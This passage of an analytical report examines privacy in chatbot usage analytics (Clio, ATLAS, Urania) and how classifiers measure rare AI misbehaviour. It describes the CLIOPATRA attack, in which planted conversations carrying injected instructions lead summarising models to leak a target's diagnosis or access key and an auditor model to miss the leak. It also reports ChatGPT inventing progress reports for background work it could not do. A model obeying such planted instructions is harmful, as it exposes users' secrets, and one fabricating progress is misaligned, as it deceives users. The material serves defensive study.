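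The attack works only if the first summary includes the target's secret, which it often did. Claude Haiku 3's summaries of the target chats included the disease 49% of the time and the patient's sex 53% of the time. The model's instructions don't mention illnesses, so it arguably did roughly what they required. Annamalai and colleagues respond that Anthropic claims to protect much more private information than the identifiers listed in those instructions.

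The researchers also tested the attack on a clearly sensitive kind of secret. In 100 invented programming requests, each containing an access key for an online service, the attack on the Claude version recovered the key in 56. The test favoured the attacker because each request told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which may have helped the key survive the summary.

### The auditor that flagged nothing

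The auditing model is Clio's last automatic protection. Annamalai and colleagues left it out of the main experiment and tested it separately, on clusters from an attacker who knew five symptoms. Across the four model families, this attacker had confidently extracted a disease from 163 clusters. The auditor should have removed these by rating them 1 or 2, but it rated none of them that low and gave more than half of them a 5, the safest score. Using the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for every family made no difference.

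These results are direct evidence that the auditor's errors are not independent of the earlier models' errors. If the auditor had matched its 98% accuracy in Anthropic's own validation, it would have caught about 160 of the 163 leaking clusters. But the attack selects for details that the earlier models had already let through, and the auditor let them through for much the same reason. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and sex are common information, and that the symptoms were generic.

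A better auditor of the same kind might not help much. A description of a 47-year-old man with a history of lung cancer doesn't identify anyone to a stranger, and nothing in the text shows that 49 of the 50 conversations behind it came from one attacker. To detect that, the provider would have to check the accounts and how similar their conversations are, and the published design of Clio's privacy audit doesn't include such a check.

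Layers that fail for different reasons therefore help more than extra layers of the same kind. For example, a check for coordinated accounts could catch an attack that every reader of the summaries misses. The attack was also less precise against a differentially private system, which a later section covers.

### How the attack scales

A target is easier to isolate in a small data set. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The attacker was right about every disease they named at all three sizes, though at 100,000 chats this covers only two targets.

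Nobody has published a result for a larger data set, although each outside study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot used about 250,000 conversations. Analysts who run such a system on only a few thousand conversations, perhaps to study one product or language, expose their users to much more risk.

Every conversation in these experiments went into the analysis, but a provider takes a random sample from far more traffic. This limits the attack, and planting more conversations doesn't remove the limit. Suppose a study samples 1% of conversations. The manager can plant 4,900 conversations instead of 49, so that about 49 reach the sample, but Dana's conversation still has only a 1% chance of being included. If she had ten similar conversations, the chance that at least one was in the sample would be about 10%.

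Planting many more conversations than the minimum also has a drawback, because the model that describes a cluster reads only 50 of its summaries. When the researchers planted 1,000 conversations among 100,000 chats, 9% of targets joined them in the Claude version. The summary of a target who joined would have about a 5% chance (50 ÷ 1,001) of being read, so the overall chance of a target joining and being read would be roughly one in 220.

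*CLIOPATRA* also argues that systems at Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have similar weaknesses, because none of their published privacy analyses considers planted conversations. For example, OpenAI publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, but an attacker could supply most of those users. The paper outlines these attacks but leaves testing them to future work. OpenAI's fixed labels should be considerably harder to exploit than Clio's written descriptions, because a model that must choose from a list can't repeat a secret.

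### Anthropic's threat model

In August 2026 Anthropic published the clusters from its pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR, so anyone can now download data that previously stayed inside the company. The accompanying appendix sets out the threat model that such releases must withstand.

It covers four kinds of harm: identity disclosure, attribute disclosure, small-group disclosure and exposure of an identifiable organisation's secrets, such as a company's unannounced plans. An attacker can do harm without identifying the exact person. Anthropic says that narrowing a cluster to twenty real people would matter much more if those people wanted advice on ending a relationship than if they liked swimming.

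Anthropic assumes that the attacker is an outsider who knows how the system works and has every published cluster, the questions asked in the study and prompts much like the real ones. The threat model excludes Anthropic's own staff and the security of its servers. It also limits the attacker's outside knowledge to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain, such as from news archives, social media and public records.

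This limit seems to leave out Dana's manager, although the draft European guidelines that Anthropic takes its criteria from count colleagues as possible attackers. The attacker in the medical experiments also knows the sort of things a friend or relative might know.

Anthropic also notes that a reader can sometimes use elimination to recover a category that the system withheld for having too few users. If a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration, the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. A statistical agency would normally withhold a second figure to prevent this. Anthropic considers the leak harmful only if it leads to one of the four harms, which is reasonable when nobody knows whose conversation it is. But someone who had planted the other 99 conversations would know that the remaining one was the target's. Anthropic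 discusses elimination and planting separately and does not consider an attacker who combines them.

### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to break its privacy protections. The lab specialises in such testing, and its members had previously built automated searches for weaknesses in systems that answer statistical queries. Anthropic gave the auditors the threat model, the clusters it was about to publish and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They had two weeks to identify a user or otherwise violate the threat model.

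The auditors did neither, but they did link one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept phrases specific to that software. Anthropic does not consider this a violation, since the auditors could not connect the project to any identifiable person, small group or organisation. It also thinks a company's private tool is very unlikely to show up this way, because a cluster needs many unrelated users and the studies excluded business customers.

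The finding still matters because distinctive wording in a cluster description survived every layer, including a review in which Anthropic's staff read all the descriptions before release. In each study, the staff edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the descriptions, for reasons that included privacy, misuse and poor quality. The wording that remained was harmless because thousands of people presumably use the software.

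Anthropic has promised several changes:

- It will substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster.
- It will change how its models write descriptions, so that they are less likely to carry over distinctive phrases.
- It will run the auditors' linking method on future data before releasing it.

The higher minimum will also make the tool less useful for finding rare misbehaviour. If a model invents a search in one of every 5,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 contains about 50 cases. With a minimum of 100 users, the system would drop the cluster containing these cases or merge it with another, even if each case came from a different user.

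The audit is the best evidence so far that a reader of these particular clusters can't easily identify anyone. Unlike the medical experiments, it covered real conversations and the entire process, including human review. But a failed search is hard to interpret without known targets. Wen and Li could measure how often AI agents identified interviewees because they knew the right answers. Anthropic doesn't mention giving the auditors any people to look for, so nobody can say what share of known targets their methods would have found. Anthropic also wrote the published account of the audit, and the lab's website has no report on it.

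The auditors also could not have tested planted conversations, because the clusters they received had already been built from conversations held in April and May.

### The dispute over planted conversations

In its threat model, Anthropic calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when to plant them or what the researchers would ask. The conversations would then have to survive random sampling, form a tight enough cluster and pass both automated and human review. Even then, they would change only a handful of abstract labels.

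Annamalai and colleagues answer that wider access and publication give attackers a stronger motive. When only Anthropic's employees could see the clusters, an outside attacker needed an employee to read the result. The August release removed that obstacle, and Anthropic hopes to expand the programme. Before the release, Desfontaines remarked that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice because Anthropic sampled its data and did not publish it, but only the first of those reasons still applies.

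The researchers also cite evidence that outsiders can insert conversations on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign in which operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 151 million requests between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The operators wanted to copy Claude's abilities, so the case shows that outsiders can send this much traffic but not that they would do so to expose users. It is also unclear how much of the traffic came through the consumer plans that Anthropic samples for research.

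Defences have since improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that they have cut the data such operators harvest by 90% to 99%. The number of conversations these operators can start may have fallen by a different amount. Even if it fell by 99% from its peak, about 30,000 conversations a day would remain.

A rough calculation supports Anthropic on cost. With the 2% success rate at 100,000 chats, and again assuming that a study samples 1% of traffic, an attacker has about a one in 5,000 chance of exposing a given person. At 4,900 planted conversations per target, the attacker would need about 25 million for each secret recovered, and probably more, since random sampling would often leave too few to reach the minimum. Dana's manager could not realistically do this. An organisation that can send 151 million requests in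 three months could, but it could probably find a cheaper way to learn someone's diagnosis.

The calculation depends on a sampling rate that Anthropic hasn't published, and the success rate could be higher or lower in a real study. Annamalai and colleagues used a question about the user's overall request, and answers to that question tend to include the subject of the conversation. If the question were whether Claude was polite, the first summary would probably leave out the disease. Newer models may also be better or worse at ignoring planted instructions.

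Anthropic's reliance on human review is also open to question. In a version of the attack designed to look innocent to reviewers, only about 15% of the successful clusters from Claude models mentioned the target's age, sex or symptoms. The attacker could still get an answer for 25% of targets, compared with 26% in the undisguised version. The researchers did not test whether trained reviewers would notice anything odd about the cluster descriptions.

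Raising the minimum cluster size will make the attack harder, mainly because the describing model becomes less likely to read the target's summary. If the model still reads only 50 summaries per cluster, raising the minimum from 50 to 500 lowers that chance from near certainty to 10%. An attacker with thousands of accounts can still fill the larger cluster.

Neither side has tested the attack on Anthropic's running system, with its real sampling, current models and human reviewers. This could be done without endangering anyone if volunteers told Claude invented secrets. An outside team could plant conversations around theirs without knowing the sampling window or the research question. Anthropic would then run an ordinary study and give the team the clusters, to see how many secrets the team could recover.

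## Counting behaviour with automated classifiers

An automated classifier is a program, now usually a language model with a written prompt, that gives each conversation or message one label from a fixed list. Researchers then publish how often each label occurred. Planted conversations can extract a secret from a system like Clio because its models write descriptions that outsiders later read, but a classifier writes no descriptions.

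### From a definition to a count

To count false claims like the one Dana received, researchers start with a written definition. They also need rules for doubtful cases, such as whether the phrase "under the current rules" implies that the chatbot looked something up.

A language model then applies the definition to a random sample of conversations. To check the model's reliability, people label some conversations by the same definition and compare their labels with the model's. They usually do this on public chats, such as those in WildChat, so that nobody has to read private ones. Finally, the researchers publish totals, leaving out groups that are too small.

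The prompts can be short. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reproduces one that OpenAI used to separate work from other use. The model has to judge whether the user's last message is likely to be related to employment and reply with only a number. The prompt includes an example of each answer and an instruction to ignore any instructions in the conversation.

Fixed labels leak less than summaries because they hold less information. A label from a list of k options carries at most log₂ k bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no question and about 8.4 bits for a list of 333 categories. A two-sentence summary can include a name, an employer and a diagnosis. Because the model labels each conversation separately, Dana's manager could plant a thousand conversations without affecting the label on Dana's conversation.

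This protection weakens as labels accumulate. Twenty-five yes-or-no labels have over 33 million possible combinations, and even one label, such as "lonely", is sensitive if attached to an account. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They keep the text private but publish the labels of every conversation, along with the volunteer's age, gender and country. Only 50 of the volunteers are women from Pakistan. If the file gives exact ages, a relative who knows one of them took part might find the labels for her conversations and learn she had asked about her health.

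A fixed list of topics also can't reveal anything that was left off it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics, then clustered them without a list. The largest cluster in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, which OpenAI's list counts simply as translation. The list's broad category "Practical Guidance" doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice.

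### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use

The best-known study of this kind is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that the study covered 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, but OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million conversations. The study covers only consumer plans and, according to Harvard (2025), excludes minors.

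Software first removed account links and identifying details (OpenAI now uses its Privacy Filter for this), and GPT-5 then labelled the messages. Deming explains on his blog, forklightning, that the team labelled individual messages instead of whole conversations because some people keep using one conversation for many topics. A single message often makes no sense alone, so the model could also read the ten before it.

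The classifiers recorded whether a message concerned work, its topic, the user's intent, how satisfied the user seemed, and which work activity it resembled. The longest list, based on an official American classification of work activities, had 333 categories. According to the privacy section of *How People Use ChatGPT*, nobody looked directly at the messages during the analysis, and the team reported no figures for groups of fewer than 100 users. In one table linking work activities to users' occupations, Deming uses an X to mark cells that were too small to publish.

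The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to mid-2025. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and the other 11%, which the study calls "Expressing", did neither. Only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection.

To validate the labels, people and the model labelled up to 149 items from WildChat for each question. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

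κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters for rare behaviour. Two raters who each say "yes" to a random 1% of conversations will agree on about 98% of them, but their κ is zero.

These are some of the results, from a copy of the validation table in the tutorial *Inter-Annotator Agreement*:

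| Question | κ between people | κ between the model and most people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message about work? | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing? | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Broad topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Quality of the interaction | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The labels for work and intent look fairly trustworthy. The model's labels agreed with the majority vote more than people's labels agreed with each other, partly because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. The bottom row is the most relevant to alignment because it alone covers how well the conversation went. People barely agreed on that label, so the model had no stable standard to match.

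Thoughtful Technologist objects that 149 items are too few to validate labels on millions of messages, and found that the prompt classed an invented work conversation as unrelated to work when it ended with a casual remark. The sample is large enough to expose a badly broken classifier for common categories, but far too small for rare ones. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of conversations, 149 random conversations would contain 0.15 cases on average.

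Anthropic has used WildChat in a similar way. For a study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025, Anthropic revised its definitions until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. If a label is rare, a model could exceed 80% agreement by always answering "no".

### Google's ATLAS

In July 2026 Google published a larger study of how people use its AI products, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 14,653,926 interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026 in the Gemini app, the search service AI Mode, and the Gemini API, which developers use to build their own products.

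ATLAS combines classifiers with clustering. Filters first remove contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information, and random identifiers replace those in the logs. A classifier then separates work from other use. A model summarises each interaction, the system discards the full text, and another program groups similar summaries. A model then assigns each cluster categories from official lists of occupations, work tasks and daily activities. Because these categories apply to the whole cluster, if 30 of 400 conversations in a cluster about wiring come from car mechanics, all 400 may still count as electricians' work.

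The system drops any cluster with fewer than 10 users, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's 100, but this rule could still affect the findings. Google reports that people use AI for only 21% of the tasks in the median occupation with any use, and that nearly a third of heavily physical occupations show no use at all. Some of the tasks with no recorded use may have had a few users whose cluster was too small to keep, or whose conversations ended up in a cluster about something else.

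ATLAS also leaves out the content of paid API requests and products such as Google Workspace and Translate, so it probably understates professional use. It classes 14% of conversational use as work, about half the share in OpenAI's study. The two studies differ in products, dates and definitions, so the gap doesn't show that Gemini users use it less for work.

Google tested its classifiers on synthetic conversations with known categories, compared their labels with human ratings, and asked people whether they approved of the model's choices. It says the classifiers did at least as well as human experts. As with Clio, a synthetic conversation written to fit one category is easier to label than a real one.

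### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

OpenAI's economists and Google mostly counted common things. If 30% of messages concern work, a classifier that mislabels 1% of the others still gives a useful estimate. The same classifier can be nearly useless for a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a thousand.

Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations contain a false claim to have checked something. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of the conversations that contain such a claim, and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it also flags 1% of those that don't.

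| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No false claim | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

About 92% of the flags are wrong (9,990 ÷ 10,890), and the measured rate is 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate. A larger sample would not help, because the number of false flags grows in proportion to the sample.

If researchers know the error rates, they can correct for them. Let p be the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The measured rate q is made up of true and false flags:

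q = sp + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. Here it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate of 0.1%.

Because q and f are almost equal, a small error in f causes a large error in the estimated rate. Even if q and s were known exactly, people would have to label about 190,000 conversations that contain no false claim to get within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. Finding no false positives in 149 such conversations would only show that f is probably below 2%.

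The other problem is that f may be different in private chats, and labelling more public ones can't solve it. WildChat consists mostly of short, casual exchanges, whereas private traffic includes long conversations in which a chatbot uses tools and refers back to earlier searches. A false-claim classifier could easily mislabel such references. If f is 1% on WildChat but 1.5% on private chats, the measured rate will be 1.59% and the formula will give 0.66%, more than six times the true rate. If f is really 0.8% on private chats, the formula gives −0.12%, which is impossible. Researchers would at least know that the negative result was wrong, but they could mistake 0.66% for a real finding.

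Sensitivity can change too. A classifier trained to recognise blunt lies in public chats may miss subtler ones elsewhere, and the formula would then give too low a rate.

Classifier accuracy can vary considerably between studies. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied OpenAI's question about intent to the donated conversations, and one of them labelled 194 of these by hand. The model's agreement with those labels was κ = 0.55, compared with 0.74 in OpenAI's own test on WildChat. Only 35% of the conversations that the model labelled "Expressing" belonged in that category. In most of the errors, users had disclosed something personal and then asked for practical help. The lower agreement can't be attributed solely to the move from public to private chats, because the study also used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, and counted whole conversations instead of messages.

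Their figures also allow a different correction, which multiplies the share of conversations flagged by the share of flags that are correct, then divides by the share of real cases that the model finds. The model labelled about 20% of recent conversations as Expressing, 35% of its flags were correct, and it found 78% of the real cases, so the true share may be nearer 9% (0.20 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78). This estimate is rough because it rests on a small sample, and the researchers treat the raw figure as an upper bound.

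The direct remedy is to check flags from the private traffic itself. If people read 500 random flags from the 10,890 in the example and found 41 correct, they could estimate that between about 640 and 1,160 of all the flags were correct. But they would have to read 500 private conversations, more than 90% of which contain no false claim. Checking flags also can't find the 100 cases that the classifier missed. People would have to read nearly 10,000 unflagged conversations, on average, to find one of those.

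Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one, provided the classifier has the same error rates on both. The false positives then mostly cancel out, and the difference between the measured rates is (s − f) times the true difference. If one model makes false claims in 0.1% of conversations and another in 0.3%, the measured rates are 1.09% and 1.27%. These raw figures make a threefold increase look like a rise of 16%, but dividing their difference by s − f, here 0.89, recovers the true gap of 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI relies on comparisons like this when it applies classifiers to replies that a new model writes to old conversations. Such comparisons can mislead if the new model's style triggers more false flags.

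### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used classifiers to study whether people become emotionally attached to ChatGPT. The classifiers were based on 25 yes-or-no questions about a conversation. Five were broad and covered signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 were narrower and covered particular cues, such as whether the user preferred the chatbot to people or the chatbot called the user "honey". To save computing time, the researchers applied a narrow question only if the answer to a related broad one was "yes".

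The researchers ran these classifiers on over 3 million conversations without reading any of them. They focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, selecting anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on any day. Among about 6,000 such users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered a typical classifier. The classifiers fired regularly for the most affected tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. An average over all ChatGPT users would have hidden this group almost completely.

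The researchers attached the labels to internal user identifiers so they could follow people over several months. Most users' rates stayed flat or fell, while a small group's rose. A history of labels about one person's loneliness is far more sensitive than a total across users. The researchers say they stored only the labels and didn't use the identifiers to look up anything beyond the survey answers.

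Survey respondents who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often in the private data. This is useful evidence that the labels reflect real differences between users, but it covers only about 400 people and doesn't give an error rate.

Phang and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial in which 981 participants used randomly assigned versions of ChatGPT. They found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional cues, and the classifiers for ChatGPT's own messages fired most often in text. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, however, most classifiers had fired 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. People looking for emotional contact had probably chosen voice, so a count from the logs alone would have made voice itself look like the cause.

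Long conversations can bias such counts. In the trial, the classifiers judged messages one at a time, and one "yes" was enough to mark the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of each other, it will mark 5% of five-message conversations but 39% of those with 50 messages. The researchers tested a correction that uses the chance of finding at least one "yes" in K randomly chosen labels:

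score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where N is the number of labels in the conversation, m is the number that are "yes", and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With K = 5, one "yes" among 50 labels counts as 0.1 instead of 1. The correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users somewhat, but they still triggered the classifiers more than others did.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

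Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment. A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so they mainly measured its potential, in three forms:

- Reality distortion is severe if the AI confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.
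- Value judgement distortion is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- Action distortion is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. These ratings gave the researchers a count of concerning cases, and they used Clio to cluster descriptions of those cases to get some idea of what they contained. In one cluster, Claude scripted romantic messages word for word and specified how many hours to wait before sending them.

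Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe forms, at 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These rates may be underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

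The published error margins cover only sampling error, and classifier errors could be much larger. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, 750 of those 1,140 would be false positives. To rule out an error rate that high, human reviewers would need to check about 6,000 harmless conversations and find none wrongly rated as severe.

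Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's. This is a weak test on a four-step scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one step of every human rating except "severe". It would exceed 95% if humans rated fewer than 5% of the test conversations "severe". The screening model also filtered out a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The study is therefore stronger evidence that such conversations exist and cluster in personal topics than it is for the 0.076% figure.

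The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who leaves feedback may also have changed. Conversations with moderate or severe potential, which concern the researchers most, received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

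### Users' moods as a clue

OpenAI has tried using signs of user unhappiness to find failures that existing classifiers don't cover. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search of past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Language models acting as judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, rate its severity from 0 to 7, and group the results into themes.

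One user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and had invented progress reports. Another lost all their data by running a spreadsheet macro that ChatGPT had written. The macro's fault became clear only from the user's reaction, so a classifier that read only ChatGPT's reply might have missed it.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan gives no absolute rate, so the doubling could be from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 5% to 10%. If worsening moods are uncommon, most violations also occur in other conversations. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they account for only 18% of all conversations with violations (0.2 ÷ 1.1). Searching for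 worsening moods would be an especially poor way to find flattery, which tends to please people. It might well miss Dana's conversation too, since she had no reason to doubt that the chatbot had checked the rules.

To test the judges, OpenAI combined real conversations with examples from red-teaming and made misbehaviour more common than it is in practice. GPT-5 matched human experts better than the older models o3 and o1 did. A judge that scores well on such a test can still be wrong in most of its flags on real traffic, where misbehaviour is rarer. For example, if a judge catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations, 99% of its flags would be correct when half the conversations contain misbehaviour, but only 8% would be correct when one in a thousand conversations does.

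The method also loses much of the privacy that fixed labels provide, because the judges output explanations of what went wrong and quote the conversation as evidence. Sheahan published paraphrased accounts of individual cases, including one about a user who wanted to make a girl cry.

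## Differentially private summaries of conversations

A provider can make a classifier's count differentially private by adding a random number to it, but this method doesn't work on text. Suppose a language model describes the cluster of 4,200 conversations about health conditions at work. There is perhaps a 1% chance that it reads Dana's summary and mentions an inherited muscle disease. If her conversation weren't in the data, the chance of the description mentioning that disease might be one in a billion. Including her conversation therefore makes the mention ten million times as likely, which differential privacy permits only if ε is above 16.

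Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real language model, and they would change with each new model. Ordinary k-means has a similar weakness, because one very unusual conversation can pull a cluster's centre towards it. Anthropic gave up on a formal guarantee for Clio partly for reasons like these.

### How Urania works

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, found a way round the problem at Google Research. In their system, the model that writes the summaries never reads a conversation. It sees only keywords that the system has chosen from noisy counts. The procedure has five steps:

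1. A language model summarises each conversation in at most 20 words, and an embedding model turns the summary into a list of numbers, as in Clio. The models handle each conversation separately, so Dana's can't affect anyone else's numbers.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. It outputs only the centres. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest one, but keeps the assignments secret.
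3. Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the count, and skips the cluster if the result is below a threshold.
4. It draws a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster. For each one, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword came up, adds noise to every count, including the zeros, and keeps the keywords with the highest results.
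5. A language model turns those keywords into a topic name and a two-sentence description.

For Dana's conversation, the keywords might be "health", "employment" and "regulations". Because one conversation can add one to each of five counts, the noise in step 4 needs a scale of 5/ε instead of 1/ε.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each use the private conversations, so their privacy losses add up:

ε = ε_clustering + ε_size + ε_keywords.

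Each conversation belongs to a single cluster, so counting keywords in a thousand clusters uses no more of the privacy budget than counting them in one. One of the tested settings uses an ε of 8 for clustering, 1 for cluster sizes and 4 for keywords, for a total of 13. If the keyword list also comes from private conversations, that adds another 1.

The last step is post-processing and adds no privacy loss, because the writing model can't reveal more about Dana than the noisy keywords already do. This holds even if her manager fills the cluster with planted conversations, since the guarantee covers every possible data set, including one written mostly by an attacker. Instructions hidden in the planted text can change the keywords for the attacker's own conversations but not for Dana's, because the model reads hers separately.

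Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, go too far in concluding that prompt injection can't make the language model reveal sensitive data. The noisy keywords can themselves reveal some information, and only a small ε keeps that amount small.

### Where the keywords come from

A keyword list can leak too. If Urania built it by collecting words from users' conversations, the name of Dana's disease might appear on it. Liu and colleagues tried four kinds of list:

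- The TF-IDF list takes words that are frequent in one conversation but rare across the collection. Noise protects the counts.
- For the second list, a language model proposes three to five keywords for each conversation.
- The public list comes from WildChat. It uses none of the conversations under study, so it needs no protection from noise.
- The hybrid list starts with the public one and adds words from private conversations where the public words don't fit.

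The first, second and fourth lists are differentially private because they use partition selection, a method for publishing only words that many conversations share. It adds noise to each word's count and keeps the word if the result exceeds

τ = ⌈(1/ε′) · ln((e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1)δ′))⌉,

where ε′ and δ′ are ε and δ divided by the number of words each conversation may contribute. The noise itself never exceeds τ in either direction. With ε = 1, five words per conversation and a δ of one in a million, τ is 66. A word from a single conversation then has less than a one in five million chance of being kept, while a word from 133 conversations always is. A word from 30 conversations has a chance of about one in 3,000.

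Several thousand words can pass this test. A language model then cuts them to about 200, with instructions to favour common and representative ones, so it would probably drop a term like "calculator hacking".

### The comparison with a simplified Clio

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and compared it with Simple-Clio, their reduced version of Clio without noise. They treated Simple-Clio's output as the correct answer. Topic coverage is the share of Simple-Clio's topics that also appeared in Urania's summaries. Similarity is how close each Urania summary is, on average, to the nearest Simple-Clio summary, where 1 means their vectors point in the same direction. A language model also judged which system's summary better described a given conversation.

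| Total ε | Topic coverage | Similarity | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | 0.76 | not tested |
| 17 | 72% | 0.75 | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 0.75 | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.75 | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.77 | 64% |

Each total ε includes 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. Every row uses the TF-IDF keyword list. With the third row's setting and other lists, coverage was 59% for the list proposed by a language model, 51% for the public list and 45% for the hybrid. Using the public list lowers the total ε to 13.

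Most of the loss comes from the clustering. With a smaller privacy budget, the private k-means algorithm finds fewer usable centres and places some of them where there are hardly any conversations. Urania produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest setting and only 300 at the strictest. Some kinds of conversation probably disappear before others, though Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which. Between the first two noisy settings, the number of summaries fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%.

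Results on the other two measures look much better, but these measures are poor at detecting missing topics. Similarity only requires each Urania summary to resemble something in Simple-Clio's output. Three hundred vague summaries can meet that requirement while leaving out most of the topics, which would explain why the score is highest at the strictest setting.

The judge's preference is also hard to accept as evidence of better summaries. Knop and Liu suggest that relying on common keywords makes summaries more concise and focused, but both systems averaged below 1.4 when a language model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5. In one published example, when a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, Simple-Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication" and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues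 acknowledge that human judges might notice this loss of detail more than a language model does.

The Urania paper tested privacy by running Simple-Clio and Urania on about 100 invented conversations, including one sensitive health conversation in half of 200 runs. A simple detector then guessed from the summaries whether that conversation had been included. The detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random run with the conversation than to a random run without it, so guessing at random gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.58 for Simple-Clio and 0.53 for Urania with ε = 21.

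The test is too small to support Knop and Liu's claim of significantly stronger protection. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The detector was also weak against both systems, although *CLIOPATRA* later showed that a better attack on a Clio-like system can be very precise. The case for Urania therefore depends on its proof and on how well it withstands stronger attacks.

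### Why a large epsilon protects so little

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai and colleagues tested their planted-conversation attack against a worst-case version of Urania. They put every possible disease on the keyword list, published clusters of any size, and released the top keywords instead of a written summary. The table shows the share of the attacker's answers that were correct.

| Models | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
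|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
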